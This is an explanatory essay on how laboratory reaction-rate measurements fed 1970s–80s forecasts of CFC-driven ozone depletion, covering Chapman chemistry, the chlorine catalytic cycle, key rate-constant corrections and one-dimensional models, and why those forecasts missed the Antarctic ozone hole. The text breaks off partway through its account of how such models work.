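# Laboratory reaction kinetics in forecasts of ozone depletion, and the Antarctic ozone hole they missed

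## The ozone layer, chlorofluorocarbons and what had to be forecast

The ozone layer is a band of the atmosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, that holds most of the Earth's ozone and absorbs much of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that were once used as coolants in almost all refrigerators and as propellants in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would release chlorine in the ozone layer and destroy some of the ozone. Over the next decade researchers made numerical forecasts of this loss by measuring the speeds of individual chemical reactions in the laboratory and combining them in computer models of the atmosphere.

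The forecasts were right that chlorine would deplete ozone. Solomon's 1999 review, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, reports that by the 1990s ozone had fallen by about 10%, roughly as predicted, near 40 kilometres, where the models put chlorine's greatest effect. But the largest loss was over Antarctica, where a British team at Halley Bay reported in 1985 that ozone overhead in October had dropped by about 30%. *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014) calls this loss unexpected in its size, date, place and season. Scientists had expected a change of a few percent, perhaps visible sometime in the twenty-first century. Their models contained reactions that chemists had measured one by one, but lacked the reactions on cloud surfaces and the further chlorine cycle that caused most of the ozone loss over the pole. People who forecast AI risks by combining the results of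 separate experiments have reason to study this case, because the ozone forecasts were built in a similar way.

### Ozone and sunlight

An ozone molecule contains three oxygen atoms (O₃), while an ordinary oxygen molecule contains two (O₂). About 90% of ozone lies in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground and ends at about 50. The rest lies in the troposphere, the air below. Even where ozone is most concentrated, it accounts for only a few thousand of every billion molecules of air. Salawitch, McBride and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* that if all the ozone came down to the surface as a pure gas, it would form a layer about 3 millimetres thick.

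Scientists measure column ozone, which is all the ozone above a point on the ground, in Dobson units (DU). One hundred DU correspond to a layer of pure ozone 1 millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. The global average is about 300 DU, and typical values run from 200 to 500, depending on latitude and season. Gordon Dobson, a British physicist, built an instrument that compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. Scientists calculate column ozone from the difference between the two. Since most ozone lies at altitudes between 10 and 30 kilometres, even a large proportional loss at 40 kilometres changes column ozone very little.

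In 1930 the geophysicist Sydney Chapman used four reactions to explain where ozone comes from. In the table, M stands for any molecule that carries off the excess energy of a collision.

| Reaction | What happens | Change in odd oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O | Light of wavelengths below 242 nanometres (billionths of a metre) splits an oxygen molecule | +2 |
| O + O₂ + M → O₃ + M | A loose atom joins an oxygen molecule and makes ozone | 0 |
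| O₃ + light → O + O₂ | Light splits ozone again | 0 |
| O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂ | A loose atom meets ozone, and both become ordinary oxygen | −2 |

The last column concerns odd oxygen, the combined count of ozone molecules and single oxygen atoms, which the later forecasts depend on. Chemists count the two together because when light splits an ozone molecule, the freed atom nearly always joins an O₂ molecule to make ozone again, usually within seconds. A count of ozone alone would show enormous losses and equally large gains that cancel out. Splitting ozone leaves odd oxygen unchanged. Only the first reaction adds to it, and only the fourth subtracts from it by slowly converting it back into O₂. Over any useful stretch of time, destroying ozone means this conversion.

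The same absorption of light heats the air, so the stratosphere is warmer towards the top. This limits vertical mixing, and the air there takes several years to turn over.

### Radicals and catalysts

Chapman's scheme held up for some decades, but by the 1960s better measurements were beginning to show that the atmosphere held less ozone than its four reactions implied, perhaps by a factor of two (Rowland, 2006, *Stratospheric ozone depletion*). The account of ozone production looked secure, so some process outside the scheme had to be removing ozone.

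Radicals caused the missing ozone removal. A radical is an atom or molecule with an odd number of electrons, and it is highly reactive because taking one more can make it stable. It usually takes that electron from an ordinary molecule, which has an even number and so becomes a new radical. The atmosphere contains at most about one radical for every hundred million ordinary molecules, so radicals seldom meet, and a chain of these reactions can run for a long time before two radicals combine and end it.

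Some of these chains are catalytic, meaning that the substance doing the work comes out unchanged at the end. Write X for the radical, which may be hydroxyl (OH), nitric oxide (NO) or a chlorine atom (Cl):

- X + O₃ → XO + O₂
- XO + O → X + O₂

Adding the two reactions cancels X and leaves O + O₃ → 2O₂, which is the same as Chapman's fourth reaction, but X provides a faster route. Each step removes one unit of odd oxygen. Because the second step regenerates X, it can react again, and a single radical can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. This is called a catalytic cycle, and it is how a trace gas can change the amount of a far more abundant one.

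The list of such cycles was incomplete for longer than the people compiling it realised. Rowland recalls a 1969 symposium in Heidelberg at which the ozone researcher Hans-Ulrich Dütsch described the stratosphere with 17 reactions among eight substances, all made of hydrogen and oxygen. Dütsch wrote that these were the "only reactions that are of importance under stratospheric conditions". Within five years other chemists had added reactions involving nitrogen and chlorine.

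### The dispute over supersonic aircraft

Nitrogen was the first concern, and it arose during a political argument over supersonic airliners. Around 1970 the US government was paying for two prototypes, with a fleet of 500 or more to follow. The airliners would have cruised at about 20 kilometres, inside the ozone layer, and jet engines heat air enough to make its nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide. A 1970 summer study of the exhaust at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that nitrogen in its various forms "may be neglected". The phrase is remembered largely because Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to refute it and later quoted it in a retrospective, Johnston (2001), in *Harold Johnston Festschrift*.

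In March 1971 a government advisory board gathered experts in Boulder, Colorado, to discuss what the aircraft might do to the atmosphere. Most of the chemical discussion concerned water vapour. In the closing session, participants strongly defeated a formal motion that the effect of nitrogen oxides on ozone may *not* be neglected, according to Johnston, Prather and Watson (1991), in *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft*. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen had proposed the year before that nitrogen oxides help to regulate natural ozone, but nobody at the meeting mentioned his proposal.

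Nobody could yet compute how exhaust would spread through the stratosphere. Johnston's method was crude but sensible: he assumed six different vertical spreads around the cruising height, from 1 kilometre to 16, and calculated the ozone loss for each. The losses ranged from 3% to 23%, so the effect was too big to ignore if the true spread was anywhere between 1 and 16 kilometres.

Congress dropped its support for the airliner in 1971, and the aircraft was never built. Congress also ordered a large research effort, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which ran until 1975. The programme paid for laboratory measurements of reaction rates and some of the first measurements of nitrogen compounds in the stratosphere. It also produced a critically reviewed database of rates for modellers. NASA took over stratospheric research in 1976 and concentrated on chlorine. Because of the work prompted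 by the airliner, instruments, models and trained people were already in place when CFCs became a public question.

Later calculations replaced the 1971 percentages. Johnston reports that the calculated ozone loss from supersonic aircraft fell almost to zero after modellers added reactions on particle surfaces, around 1990, while the observed loss from CFCs was much larger than the models had calculated. Omitting these reactions had made the aircraft forecast too high and helped to make the CFC forecast too low.

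### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chemists first made CFCs in 1928, as coolants for refrigerators. The gases react with almost nothing at room temperature, turn liquid at modest pressures and dissolve many impurities. Industry found uses for all three properties, and demand for CFCs in aerosol sprays, car air conditioners, plastic foams and electronics cleaning grew by about 10% a year from 1950 to 1975. The two most abundant CFCs are CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂).

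In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock took an extremely sensitive detector on a voyage from England to Antarctica and found CFC-11 in every air sample. The concentrations were only 40 to 70 parts per trillion, but at those levels the whole troposphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as manufacturers had ever made. Rowland heard about the result in 1972 and wondered what would eventually happen to the gas.

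Rowland describes considering the usual processes that remove gases from the lower atmosphere. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as molecular chlorine in about an hour. Rain washes out soluble ones such as hydrogen chloride within months. Hydroxyl radicals react with almost any compound that has a carbon–hydrogen bond. CFCs are transparent to the light that reaches the lower atmosphere, barely dissolve in water and contain no hydrogen, so none of these processes removes them.

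Only hard ultraviolet light is left. CFC-11 absorbs wavelengths shorter than about 230 nanometres, and the oxygen and ozone overhead keep that light away from the lower atmosphere. A molecule has to drift up to about 30 kilometres, above more than 98% of the air, before enough of it gets through. There the light knocks off a chlorine atom:

CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → Cl + CCl₂F

The shield that protects CFCs on the way up is thus the ozone layer itself, and they come apart in the middle of it.

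Air enters the stratosphere mainly over the tropics, rises at only about 0.4 millimetres a second (some 35 metres a day), then moves towards the poles and sinks. According to Solomon, each five-year circuit takes only about 10% of the troposphere's air through the upper stratosphere, where most of its CFC-11 breaks down. Destroying the bulk of the gas therefore takes about ten circuits, which gives it a lifetime of about 50 years. Lifetime here means the time it takes to remove about 63% of the gas. This part of the forecast was very good from the start. Rowland and Molina's early estimates were 40 to 60 years for CFC-11 and 75 to 150 for CFC-12, and the current values are 52 and 102.

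Half a century is enough time for winds to mix a gas around the world. Most emissions came from the Northern Hemisphere, but concentrations at the South Pole trail those in the north by only about a year, and total chlorine above Antarctica is nearly the same as above the industrial countries. The supply of chlorine therefore gave no reason to worry about the Antarctic in particular.

### Reservoirs, clouds and the polar vortex

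A freed chlorine atom destroys ozone until it reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl) or, as chlorine monoxide (ClO), combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). These two compounds are called reservoir species because they store chlorine in a form that does not destroy ozone. Hydroxyl radicals eventually free the chlorine from HCl, and sunlight splits ClONO₂, but at any moment the reservoirs hold most of the chlorine that CFCs have released into the ozone layer at middle latitudes. Ozone loss therefore depends on how the chlorine is divided between its active and stored forms, as well as on the total amount of chlorine.

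All the reactions described so far, except those driven directly by light, take place between gas molecules. Chemists call these gas-phase, or homogeneous, reactions. A surface, or heterogeneous, reaction takes place on or inside a solid or liquid particle, and it can be fast even between molecules that hardly react in the gas.

The stratosphere is usually too dry and too warm for clouds, but in the polar winter it gets cold enough. Below about −78 °C, nitric acid and water condense into polar stratospheric clouds, and at still lower temperatures ice particles also form. Members of Antarctic expeditions described such clouds around the beginning of the twentieth century. The clouds form somewhere over Antarctica for about five months of the year, and over the Arctic for one to four months in most winters.

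The polar vortex is a ring of strong west-to-east winds that forms around each pole in winter, when the air inside it cools without sunlight. It keeps milder air out, so the chemical changes the clouds cause can build up for weeks or months. The southern vortex is colder and steadier than the northern one, largely because the Northern Hemisphere's mountains and contrasts between land and sea disturb the northern vortex.

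### Why nobody could wait for the damage

Waiting for harm to appear before tightening the rules, as governments can with most pollutants, would have worked badly for chlorofluorocarbons. Rowland and Molina (1975) calculated in *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment* that if emissions stopped only after causing an observable loss of ozone, the loss would keep growing for some time and remain significant for a century or more. Physics Today (1975) estimated that ozone would reach its lowest level ten or more years after the last release, because gas already in the troposphere would still be rising into the stratosphere.

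Recovery would be slow because CFCs have long lifetimes. Even if all emissions stopped, about 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 in the air would remain after fifty years. Manufacturing replacement ozone would also be impractical because of the power required. A 1977 estimate that Solomon cites puts the solar power that produces the ozone layer at about 20 trillion watts, roughly three times all the power humanity generated in 1970.

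A small loss would also be hard to detect, because ozone varies from day to day and with the seasons. That variation can mask a decline of a few percent for years while the gases accumulate.

Later events support this time scale. Governments agreed in 1987 to control CFCs, and global production ended in 2010, apart from small exemptions. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only around 2066, provided current policies hold, according to its *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Anyone deciding in the 1970s whether to restrict the gases therefore had to rely on a calculation of harm that no instrument had yet detected, and that calculation had to start from the speeds of the reactions.

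## Measuring reaction rates and calculating the chlorine cycle

The speed of a reaction depends on how often the reacting molecules meet and on how often a meeting succeeds. For two gases A and B, chemists write

rate = k[A][B]

The square brackets stand for concentrations, in molecules per cubic centimetre, and k is the rate constant. Concentrations vary with altitude, season and time of day, but k depends only on the reaction, the temperature and sometimes the pressure. A value measured in the laboratory therefore also holds in the stratosphere under the same conditions. When almost every collision leads to a reaction, k is about 10⁻¹⁰ cubic centimetres per molecule per second, and most rate constants in ozone chemistry are smaller.

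Reaction rates of radicals are hard to measure because radicals last for milliseconds and react with each other and with the walls of the apparatus. A less sensitive detector needs a higher concentration of radicals, which sets off several reactions at once. *Rate constants for reactions of ClOx of atmospheric interest* (Watson, 1977) compared the methods then in use. Ultraviolet absorption in a typical flow experiment needed about 10¹³ molecules of chlorine monoxide (ClO) per cubic centimetre, while a well-designed mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, could detect about 10⁹. At the lower concentration, two radicals hardly ever meet, so the experimenter can study one reaction at a time.

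### A direct measurement of HO₂ + NO

The hydroperoxyl radical (HO₂) reacts with nitric oxide:

HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂

The reaction of HO₂ with NO affects chlorine indirectly, because it produces hydroxyl (OH), which frees chlorine from HCl. Until 1977, nobody had measured its rate constant, k, by monitoring the loss of HO₂. Experimenters instead let it compete with another reaction that consumed HO₂, usually that of HO₂ with itself, and measured a stable product at the end. They then calculated k using an assumed list of reactions and a published rate constant for the competing one, so an error in either would carry over into k.

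Howard and Evenson (1977), in *Kinetics of the Reaction of HO2 with NO*, detected the HO2 radical directly. Carleton Howard worked at the US government's Aeronomy Laboratory in Boulder and Kenneth Evenson at the National Bureau of Standards. An association of chemical manufacturers paid for part of the work through its fluorocarbon research panel.

Howard and Evenson used a discharge-flow tube, a pipe 2.54 centimetres wide through which helium carried the radicals at a steady speed. The tube is named for the electrical discharge that usually breaks up molecules at the upstream end to start the chemistry. They added NO through a movable inlet 5 to 50 centimetres upstream of the detector. The reaction time was the distance from the inlet to the detector divided by the flow speed. At 1,290 centimetres a second, a distance of 45 centimetres gave a reaction time of 35 thousandths of a second.

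The experimenters detected the radicals by laser magnetic resonance. A radical's unpaired electron makes it magnetic, so a magnetic field shifts the frequencies of light the radical absorbs. The laser had a fixed wavelength of 118.6 micrometres, in the far infrared, and the experimenters adjusted the field until the radicals absorbed the laser's light. The drop in laser power was proportional to the number of radicals in the beam. The instrument could detect HO₂ at concentrations as low as about 2 × 10⁹ molecules per cubic centimetre, and OH as low as about 10⁷.

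With so little HO₂ in the tube, they could supply more than 100 times as much NO. The reaction then used up only a negligible share of the NO, and k[NO] stayed constant along the tube. Chemists call these pseudo-first-order conditions, because the loss of HO₂ now depends on only one changing concentration:

[HO₂] at distance z = [HO₂] at the start × exp(−k[NO]z/v)

Here v is the flow speed. A plot of the logarithm of the HO₂ signal against distance gives a straight line. Multiplying its slope by v and dividing by [NO] gives k. If the tube holds 4 × 10¹² NO molecules per cubic centimetre and k is 8.1 × 10⁻¹², HO₂ falls to about a third of its starting value over 45 centimetres at the speed above, which is an easy change to measure. The experimenter needs to know the absolute amount of NO but only the relative amount of HO₂, so the radical detector does not need an absolute calibration.

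Howard and Evenson then measured k in three ways that had different weaknesses.

| Scheme | How they made HO₂ | What they measured | Runs | Average k (× 10⁻¹²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Hydrogen atoms + O₂ | Disappearance of HO₂ | 5 | 7.7 |
| Scavenger | Fluorine atoms + hydrogen peroxide | Disappearance of HO₂, with a second gas removing OH | 6 | 8.3 |
| Product detection | Fluorine atoms + hydrogen peroxide | Growth of NO₂ | 5 | 8.4 |

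Hydrogen peroxide left over from making HO₂ reacts with the OH that the main reaction produces and forms HO₂ again, which would make HO₂ seem to disappear too slowly. To prevent this, Howard and Evenson added a scavenger, trifluorochloroethylene, which removes OH at least 2,000 times faster than it removes HO₂. In the product scheme they left the scavenger out, so HO₂ and OH kept converting into each other and settled into a constant ratio while NO₂ built up steadily along the tube. They calculated k by dividing the rate of that build-up by [HO₂] and [NO]. Only this scheme needed an absolute calibration for HO₂.

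The average was (8.1 ± 1.5) × 10⁻¹² at 296 K (23 °C). This was much larger than every earlier result, and Howard and Evenson accepted that readers would doubt it, so they tested the obvious alternative explanations. If the tube wall had been speeding up the reaction, doubling the rate at which it destroyed radicals should have changed the result, but the result stayed the same. The radicals also responded at once when the NO was switched on or off, without the delay expected if a surface first had to become active. Excess energy in freshly made HO₂ was another possible explanation, but the laser detected molecules in their lowest energy state, and the amount of HO₂ lost matched the amount of OH formed.

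*Chlorofluoromethanes and the Stratosphere*, a NASA assessment (Hudson, 1977), had been using 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ for this rate constant, a value about 23 times smaller. The assessment identifies a likely reason for the difference in its main source, a 1975 study by Hack, Hoyermann and Wagner. Their method of making HO₂ left NO in the tube. If NO reacts with HO₂ as fast as Howard and Evenson found, it would have turned HO₂ back into OH during the experiment and made the reaction look slow. Because the error came from the reaction under study, the old data would not have exposed it.

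The new value has lasted, and Burkholder, Sander and colleagues (2015) recommend 8.0 × 10⁻¹² at 298 K, with an uncertainty of about 15%, in *Chemical Kinetics and Photochemical Data for Use in Atmospheric Studies*. In 1977 it immediately raised the forecast ozone loss from CFCs.

### An earlier mistake with ClO

Chemists had already had a similar failure with the reaction at the centre of the chlorine forecast, ClO + O. Early experimenters often started from chlorine dioxide (OClO) and added either oxygen atoms or nitric oxide. Watson explains what they missed. Writing X for O or NO, the reactions are:

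- X + OClO → XO + ClO (slow, k about 5 × 10⁻¹³)
- X + ClO → XO + Cl (fast, k above 10⁻¹¹)
- Cl + OClO → ClO + ClO (fast, k about 6 × 10⁻¹¹)

Once the first reaction has made a little ClO, the other two produce more. One ClO molecule becomes a chlorine atom, which reacts with OClO to make two ClO molecules. The OClO disappears far faster than the first reaction alone could remove it. The experimenters' detectors were too insensitive to isolate the third reaction, so they did not know its rate. They attributed its effect to the first reaction and overestimated the rate constant for O + OClO about a hundredfold. Watson concluded that modellers also had to reject the values for O + ClO and NO + ClO from the same experiments.

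In both cases a rate constant was wrong because the experimenter had left out a reaction or used a wrong value for one. Repeating the experiment would have reduced the quoted uncertainty without correcting the result. More sensitive detectors helped because they could follow the radical under conditions in which only one reaction mattered.

### Temperature and pressure

Much of the ozone layer is between about 200 and 250 K, or −73 to −23 °C, while most laboratory work took place near 298 K. Chemists bridge the gap with the Arrhenius equation:

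k = A exp(−B/T)

T is the temperature in kelvins. B, also in kelvins, reflects the energy barrier that colliding molecules have to get over, and A is the value k would have without that barrier. A large B makes a reaction much slower in the cold, since fewer collisions have enough energy.

The rate constants that Hudson lists differ in how strongly they depend on temperature. For ClO + O the formula is 7.7 × 10⁻¹¹ exp(−130/T), which gives 5.0 × 10⁻¹¹ at 298 K and 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹ at 230 K, a fall of about an eighth. For the reaction of chlorine atoms with methane, which converts the chlorine to HCl, a form that does not destroy ozone, the formula is 7.2 × 10⁻¹² exp(−1260/T). Cooling from 298 to 230 K slows that reaction by a factor of about 3.5. A model that used room-temperature values throughout would convert chlorine to HCl too quickly and underestimate the ozone loss.

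Some reactions, such as HO₂ + NO, speed up in the cold. The 2015 recommendation for this reaction has B = −270, which makes k about a third larger at 230 K than at 298 K. Burkholder and colleagues explain that in reactions of this kind the two molecules first form a short-lived complex, which then either breaks apart into the products or goes back to the starting materials. How often each happens depends on the energy in the complex, and the simple picture of a single barrier does not apply.

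Pressure affects the rate of a reaction in which two molecules combine into one. The new molecule holds the energy released by the bond and will break up again unless a third molecule, M, carries some of that energy away. At low pressure, doubling the amount of air doubles the rate. At high enough pressure there is always an M nearby, and adding more makes no difference. Between these limits, the experimenter has to measure the rate at the pressure of interest or calculate it from theory.

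Chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), one of the two main reservoirs, forms in such a reaction, ClO + NO₂ + M. By 1977 three groups had measured the reaction's rate, all at pressures of 6 torr or less (sea-level pressure is 760 torr). Nobody had measured it at about 50 torr, the relevant pressure in the stratosphere, so Hudson's panel relied on a theoretical calculation to estimate the rate there. Nobody had yet established exactly what the reaction produced, either.

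### Choosing one value from many

Modellers needed a single rate constant for each reaction, but published measurements often disagreed, so expert panels chose the values. In January 1977 NASA gathered more than 60 scientists at Airlie House in Virginia to assess the threat from CFCs. A working group led by W. B. DeMore of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre in California, drew up a table of 104 numbered gas reactions, with a recommended rate constant for nearly all of them and a note on each choice. The group met again that summer and revised the table to include Howard's result.

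Some of the disagreements were large. When light of 313 nanometres splits ozone, a fraction of the freed oxygen atoms carry extra energy and go on to make OH. Published values for that fraction at room temperature ran from 0.1 to 1.0. Two sets of measurements of these energetic atoms' later reactions, one from Boulder and one from Cambridge in England, differed by more than the known errors of either. The group adopted the Boulder set but wrote that it could not rule out the Cambridge set.

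Different techniques gave different temperature dependences for the reaction of chlorine atoms with methane, and the group could find no serious fault in any study. It chose the direct measurements at stratospheric temperatures and set wider error limits on the side where the competing results lay.

According to Hudson, the panel based its recommended rates entirely on laboratory measurements, extended in a few places by theory, and never did any "tuning" of the rates to fit measurements of the stratosphere. This mattered because a modeller who is free to adjust a hundred rate constants can make a model match the observed atmosphere even if its chemistry is wrong. Because the panel kept laboratory and atmospheric evidence separate, a mismatch between a model and the atmosphere meant that a rate was wrong, a measurement was wrong or a process was missing.

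However, the rule could not fill gaps in the list. The laboratory evidence was weak for one entry, the reaction of two ClO molecules in the presence of a third molecule, M, and the table gives "No recommendation" instead of a rate constant. A three-body reaction between two ClO molecules was later found to start the cycle that causes most of the ozone loss over Antarctica.

In the same year, 1977, NASA founded a standing Panel for Data Evaluation to continue the work. The panel publishes a revised table every two to three years for people who model the atmosphere, according to NASA JPL. Howard became a contributor with the fifth edition in 1982, according to NOAA, the US agency that ran his laboratory. The twentieth edition came out in 2025, according to NOAA's *NASA/JPL Data Evaluations*.

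The panel still relies largely on judgement, and Burkholder and colleagues write that no fixed algorithm suits every reaction. Usually the members discard studies in which side reactions could have distorted the result and average the remaining values at 298 K. They then scale each set of measurements so that all agree at that temperature, and fit B to the combined data. The scaling stops a study with a constant error, such as one from a badly calibrated flow meter, from distorting the temperature dependence. The members also judge the uncertainty of the result from what they know of each technique. They concede that they cannot quantify unknown errors, and that past revisions have moved some recommended values well outside their stated limits.

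### The argument of 1974

Molina and Rowland made their calculation three years before the Airlie House table. They used the rate constants they could find, including those in *Chemical kinetics data survey vi*, by Hampson, Garvin and colleagues (1973), which covered twelve gas reactions of atmospheric interest. Specialists already knew about the chlorine cycle. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had presented it at a meeting in Kyoto in 1973, and Molina and Rowland cited them. Molina and Rowland's contribution was to identify a large and growing source of chlorine that reached the right altitude.

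Molina and Rowland first calculated how fast sunlight breaks up CFCs. Oxygen and ozone block most short ultraviolet light but let some through at wavelengths of about 175 to 220 nanometres. Molina and Rowland measured how strongly the two main CFCs absorb light in and just beyond the long-wave end of this range, and combined the results with estimates of the sunlight at each altitude. At 30 kilometres, the break-up rate was about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per second for CFC-11 and 3 × 10⁻⁸ for CFC-12. A CFC-11 molecule that stayed at that altitude would last about 39 days on average, and a CFC-12 molecule a little over a year. At 20 kilometres, both break up about 100 times more slowly and would last roughly ten years and a century, respectively. The light intensities were uncertain by a factor of two or three, and Molina and Rowland repeated the calculation with break-up rates changed by at least that much.

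Most of the chlorine would therefore be released between 25 and 35 kilometres. Each molecule releases more than one chlorine atom, because the fragment left after the first atom breaks off also breaks down. Molina and Rowland expected two or three chlorine atoms from each molecule of CFC-11 and two from each molecule of CFC-12.

A free chlorine atom then goes round the catalytic cycle:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
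- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step is slower because oxygen atoms are much scarcer than ozone. Chlorine therefore spends most of its active time as ClO, and Molina and Rowland calculated that ClO would usually outnumber Cl by more than ten to one. A balloon experiment over Texas tested this in 1976. Its instruments rose to 43 kilometres on three days and measured both species while descending by parachute. Hudson reports about 100 ClO molecules for every chlorine atom at 40 kilometres and about 1,000 at 35. Both species were at least as abundant as the models of the day predicted.

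ClO can also react with nitric oxide, giving Cl and NO₂. Sunlight soon splits the NO₂ and releases an oxygen atom, so this sequence destroys no odd oxygen overall. Molina and Rowland found that the reaction with nitric oxide often ran about as fast as ClO + O. They argued that it would not directly slow ClO + O, since most of the active chlorine would still be ClO.

The cycle stops when a chlorine atom takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes HCl. Molina and Rowland put the rate constant for this reaction at about a thousandth of that for Cl + O₃. Ozone can also outnumber methane by around ten to one, and a chlorine atom is then about 10,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane. The 1977 recommendations would make the ratio of the rate constants nearer three thousandths at 230 K, so the chain would be shorter but still long.

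HCl is only a pause, which ends when hydroxyl frees the chlorine:

OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

The cycle then repeats until the chlorine sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out as HCl. Rowland later estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules on average. How long each pause lasts depends on the amount of OH, which was known only roughly in 1974. That uncertainty was a weak point in the calculation, and it is why the speed of HO₂ + NO mattered so much three years later.

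To judge the size of the effect, Molina and Rowland compared chlorine with the nitrogen oxides, which chemists already accepted as helping to control natural ozone. The slow step of the nitrogen cycle is NO₂ + O. At stratospheric temperatures, ClO reacts with oxygen atoms about six times faster than NO₂ does, so active chlorine is the more efficient catalyst per molecule. The 1977 values lower this ratio to just under five at 230 K.

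The calculation also required the rate at which CFCs would release chlorine. World production in 1972 was about 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 0.5 million tonnes of CFC-12. If output stayed at that level, the amount in the air would rise until sunlight destroyed the gases as fast as factories made them. For CFC-11, 0.3 million tonnes is about 1.3 × 10³³ molecules. Averaged over the Earth's surface and the seconds in a year, sunlight would then destroy about 0.8 × 10⁷ molecules of CFC-11 per square centimetre per second, and 1.5 × 10⁷ of CFC-12. Each CFC-11 molecule would release two to three chlorine atoms and each CFC-12 molecule two, for a total of about 5 × 10⁷ chlorine atoms per square centimetre per second.

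Estimates of the natural supply of nitric oxide to the stratosphere ranged from 2.5 to 15 × 10⁷ in the same units. An earlier calculation for high-flying aircraft had found that adding 5 × 10⁷ at around 25 kilometres would reduce column ozone by 6%. CFCs were on course to supply as much chlorine, which destroys ozone faster than nitric oxide does.

The comparison established that the effect on ozone could hardly be negligible, using only a handful of rate constants, none of which had to be very accurate. Molina and Rowland did not use it to calculate a percentage of ozone lost. Equal supplies of chlorine and nitrogen would not necessarily do equal damage, since the two spend different shares of their time in reservoirs and act most strongly at different altitudes. Molina and Rowland also noted that they had included only gas-phase reactions, because almost nothing was known about chlorine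 on particle surfaces.

### Ozone loss at 40 and 18 kilometres

The cycle's effect at any height follows from its slow step. Since each of the two steps removes one unit of odd oxygen, the cycle removes it at the rate

loss = 2k[ClO][O]

where k is the rate constant for ClO + O. The factor of two assumes that the two steps keep pace with each other, which they do in sunlight because chlorine atoms react with ozone in less than a second.

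The table applies the formula at 40 kilometres, where the models predicted chlorine would have its greatest effect, and at 18 kilometres, in the part of the ozone layer that the hole later emptied. The values of k come from Hudson's formula. The concentrations are round daytime figures, chosen to show rough magnitudes, and the ClO concentration is the same at both heights to make the effect of the oxygen atoms easier to see.

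| | 40 km | 18 km |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 250 K | 200 K |
| Ozone (molecules per cm³) | 5 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Oxygen atoms (per cm³) | 5 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10⁶ |
| ClO (molecules per cm³) | 4 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁷ |
| k for ClO + O | 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Odd oxygen lost (per cm³ per second) | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 3.2 × 10³ |
| Time to remove an amount equal to all the ozone | 3 days | 40 years |

The balloon data provide a rough check on the first column. If ClO turned back into Cl only by reacting with oxygen atoms, these concentrations would give about 200 ClO molecules for every chlorine atom at 40 kilometres. ClO also forms Cl by reacting with nitric oxide, which lowers the ratio towards the measured value of about 100.

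Sunlight constantly makes new ozone at 40 kilometres, so the ozone there does not vanish in three days. Production and loss are both fast at that height, and extra chlorine lowers the level of ozone at which they balance. At 18 kilometres the same amount of ClO has almost no effect on a human timescale, although there is eight times as much ozone.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the oxygen atoms. The reaction that turns them back into ozone needs both an O₂ molecule and a third molecule. Air is about 30 times denser at 18 kilometres than at 40, so density alone makes this reaction about 900 times faster at the lower height. The lower temperature speeds it up further, and less ultraviolet light reaches that height to split the ozone. As a result, there is about one oxygen atom for every 4 million ozone molecules at 18 kilometres, compared with one for every thousand at 40. The IPCC,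 the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, gives the same reason for the steep rise in the speed of such cycles between 25 and 40 kilometres.

Anyone who trusted this cycle had good reason to look for ozone loss at high altitudes and to expect very little in the lower stratosphere. They would have expected even less in the polar spring, because the low Sun splits less ozone, which puts the figure of a million oxygen atoms on the high side. More chlorine alone would not have changed this conclusion. Even with 100 times as much ClO at 18 kilometres, the cycle would need almost five months of unbroken daylight to remove the ozone, whereas the ozone hole develops within a single spring. The hole required both a way to produce that much ClO and the cycle that starts with two ClO molecules, which can run without oxygen atoms.

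## Turning rates into a forecast: the published numbers from 1974 to 1985

The calculation for 40 and 18 kilometres took the concentrations as given, but a forecast has to calculate them, because ozone, ClO and oxygen atoms affect one another and change as chlorine accumulates. Most forecasts between 1974 and 1985 came from one-dimensional models, which represent the atmosphere by altitude and average over latitude and longitude. Their estimates of the eventual loss of column ozone ranged from 15–20% down to 3–5%, according to Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the WMO's 1985 assessment. Most of that spread came from new measurements of reaction rates and from reactions that modellers had overlooked.

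### How a one-dimensional model works

The modeller divides the atmosphere into layers and writes a continuity equation for each substance. It states that the amount in a layer changes only through production, loss and movement:

∂n/∂t = P − Ln − ∂φ/∂z

Here n is the concentration of the substance, t is time and z is altitude. P is the rate at which reactions make the substance, and Ln is the rate at which they destroy it. The flux φ is the net number of molecules moving upward through each square centimetre per second. If more molecules enter a layer from below than leave at the top, the concentration in the layer rises.

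The laboratory rate constants enter through P and L. For ClO, P includes k[Cl][O₃], while L includes the rate constants for ClO's reactions with oxygen atoms and nitric oxide, each multiplied by the concentration of the other reactant. Those concentrations come from their own continuity equations, so changing one rate constant can alter the calculated amount of nearly every substance in the model.

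For the flux, modellers assumed that air mixes vertically in the way that a drop of ink spreads through water:

φ = −K N ∂(n/N)/∂z

N is the concentration of all air molecules, so n/N is the substance's share of the air. A substance moves from altitudes where its share is high to altitudes where it is low. CFCs move up because sunlight destroys them at the top, and HCl moves down. K, the eddy diffusion coefficient, sets the speed.

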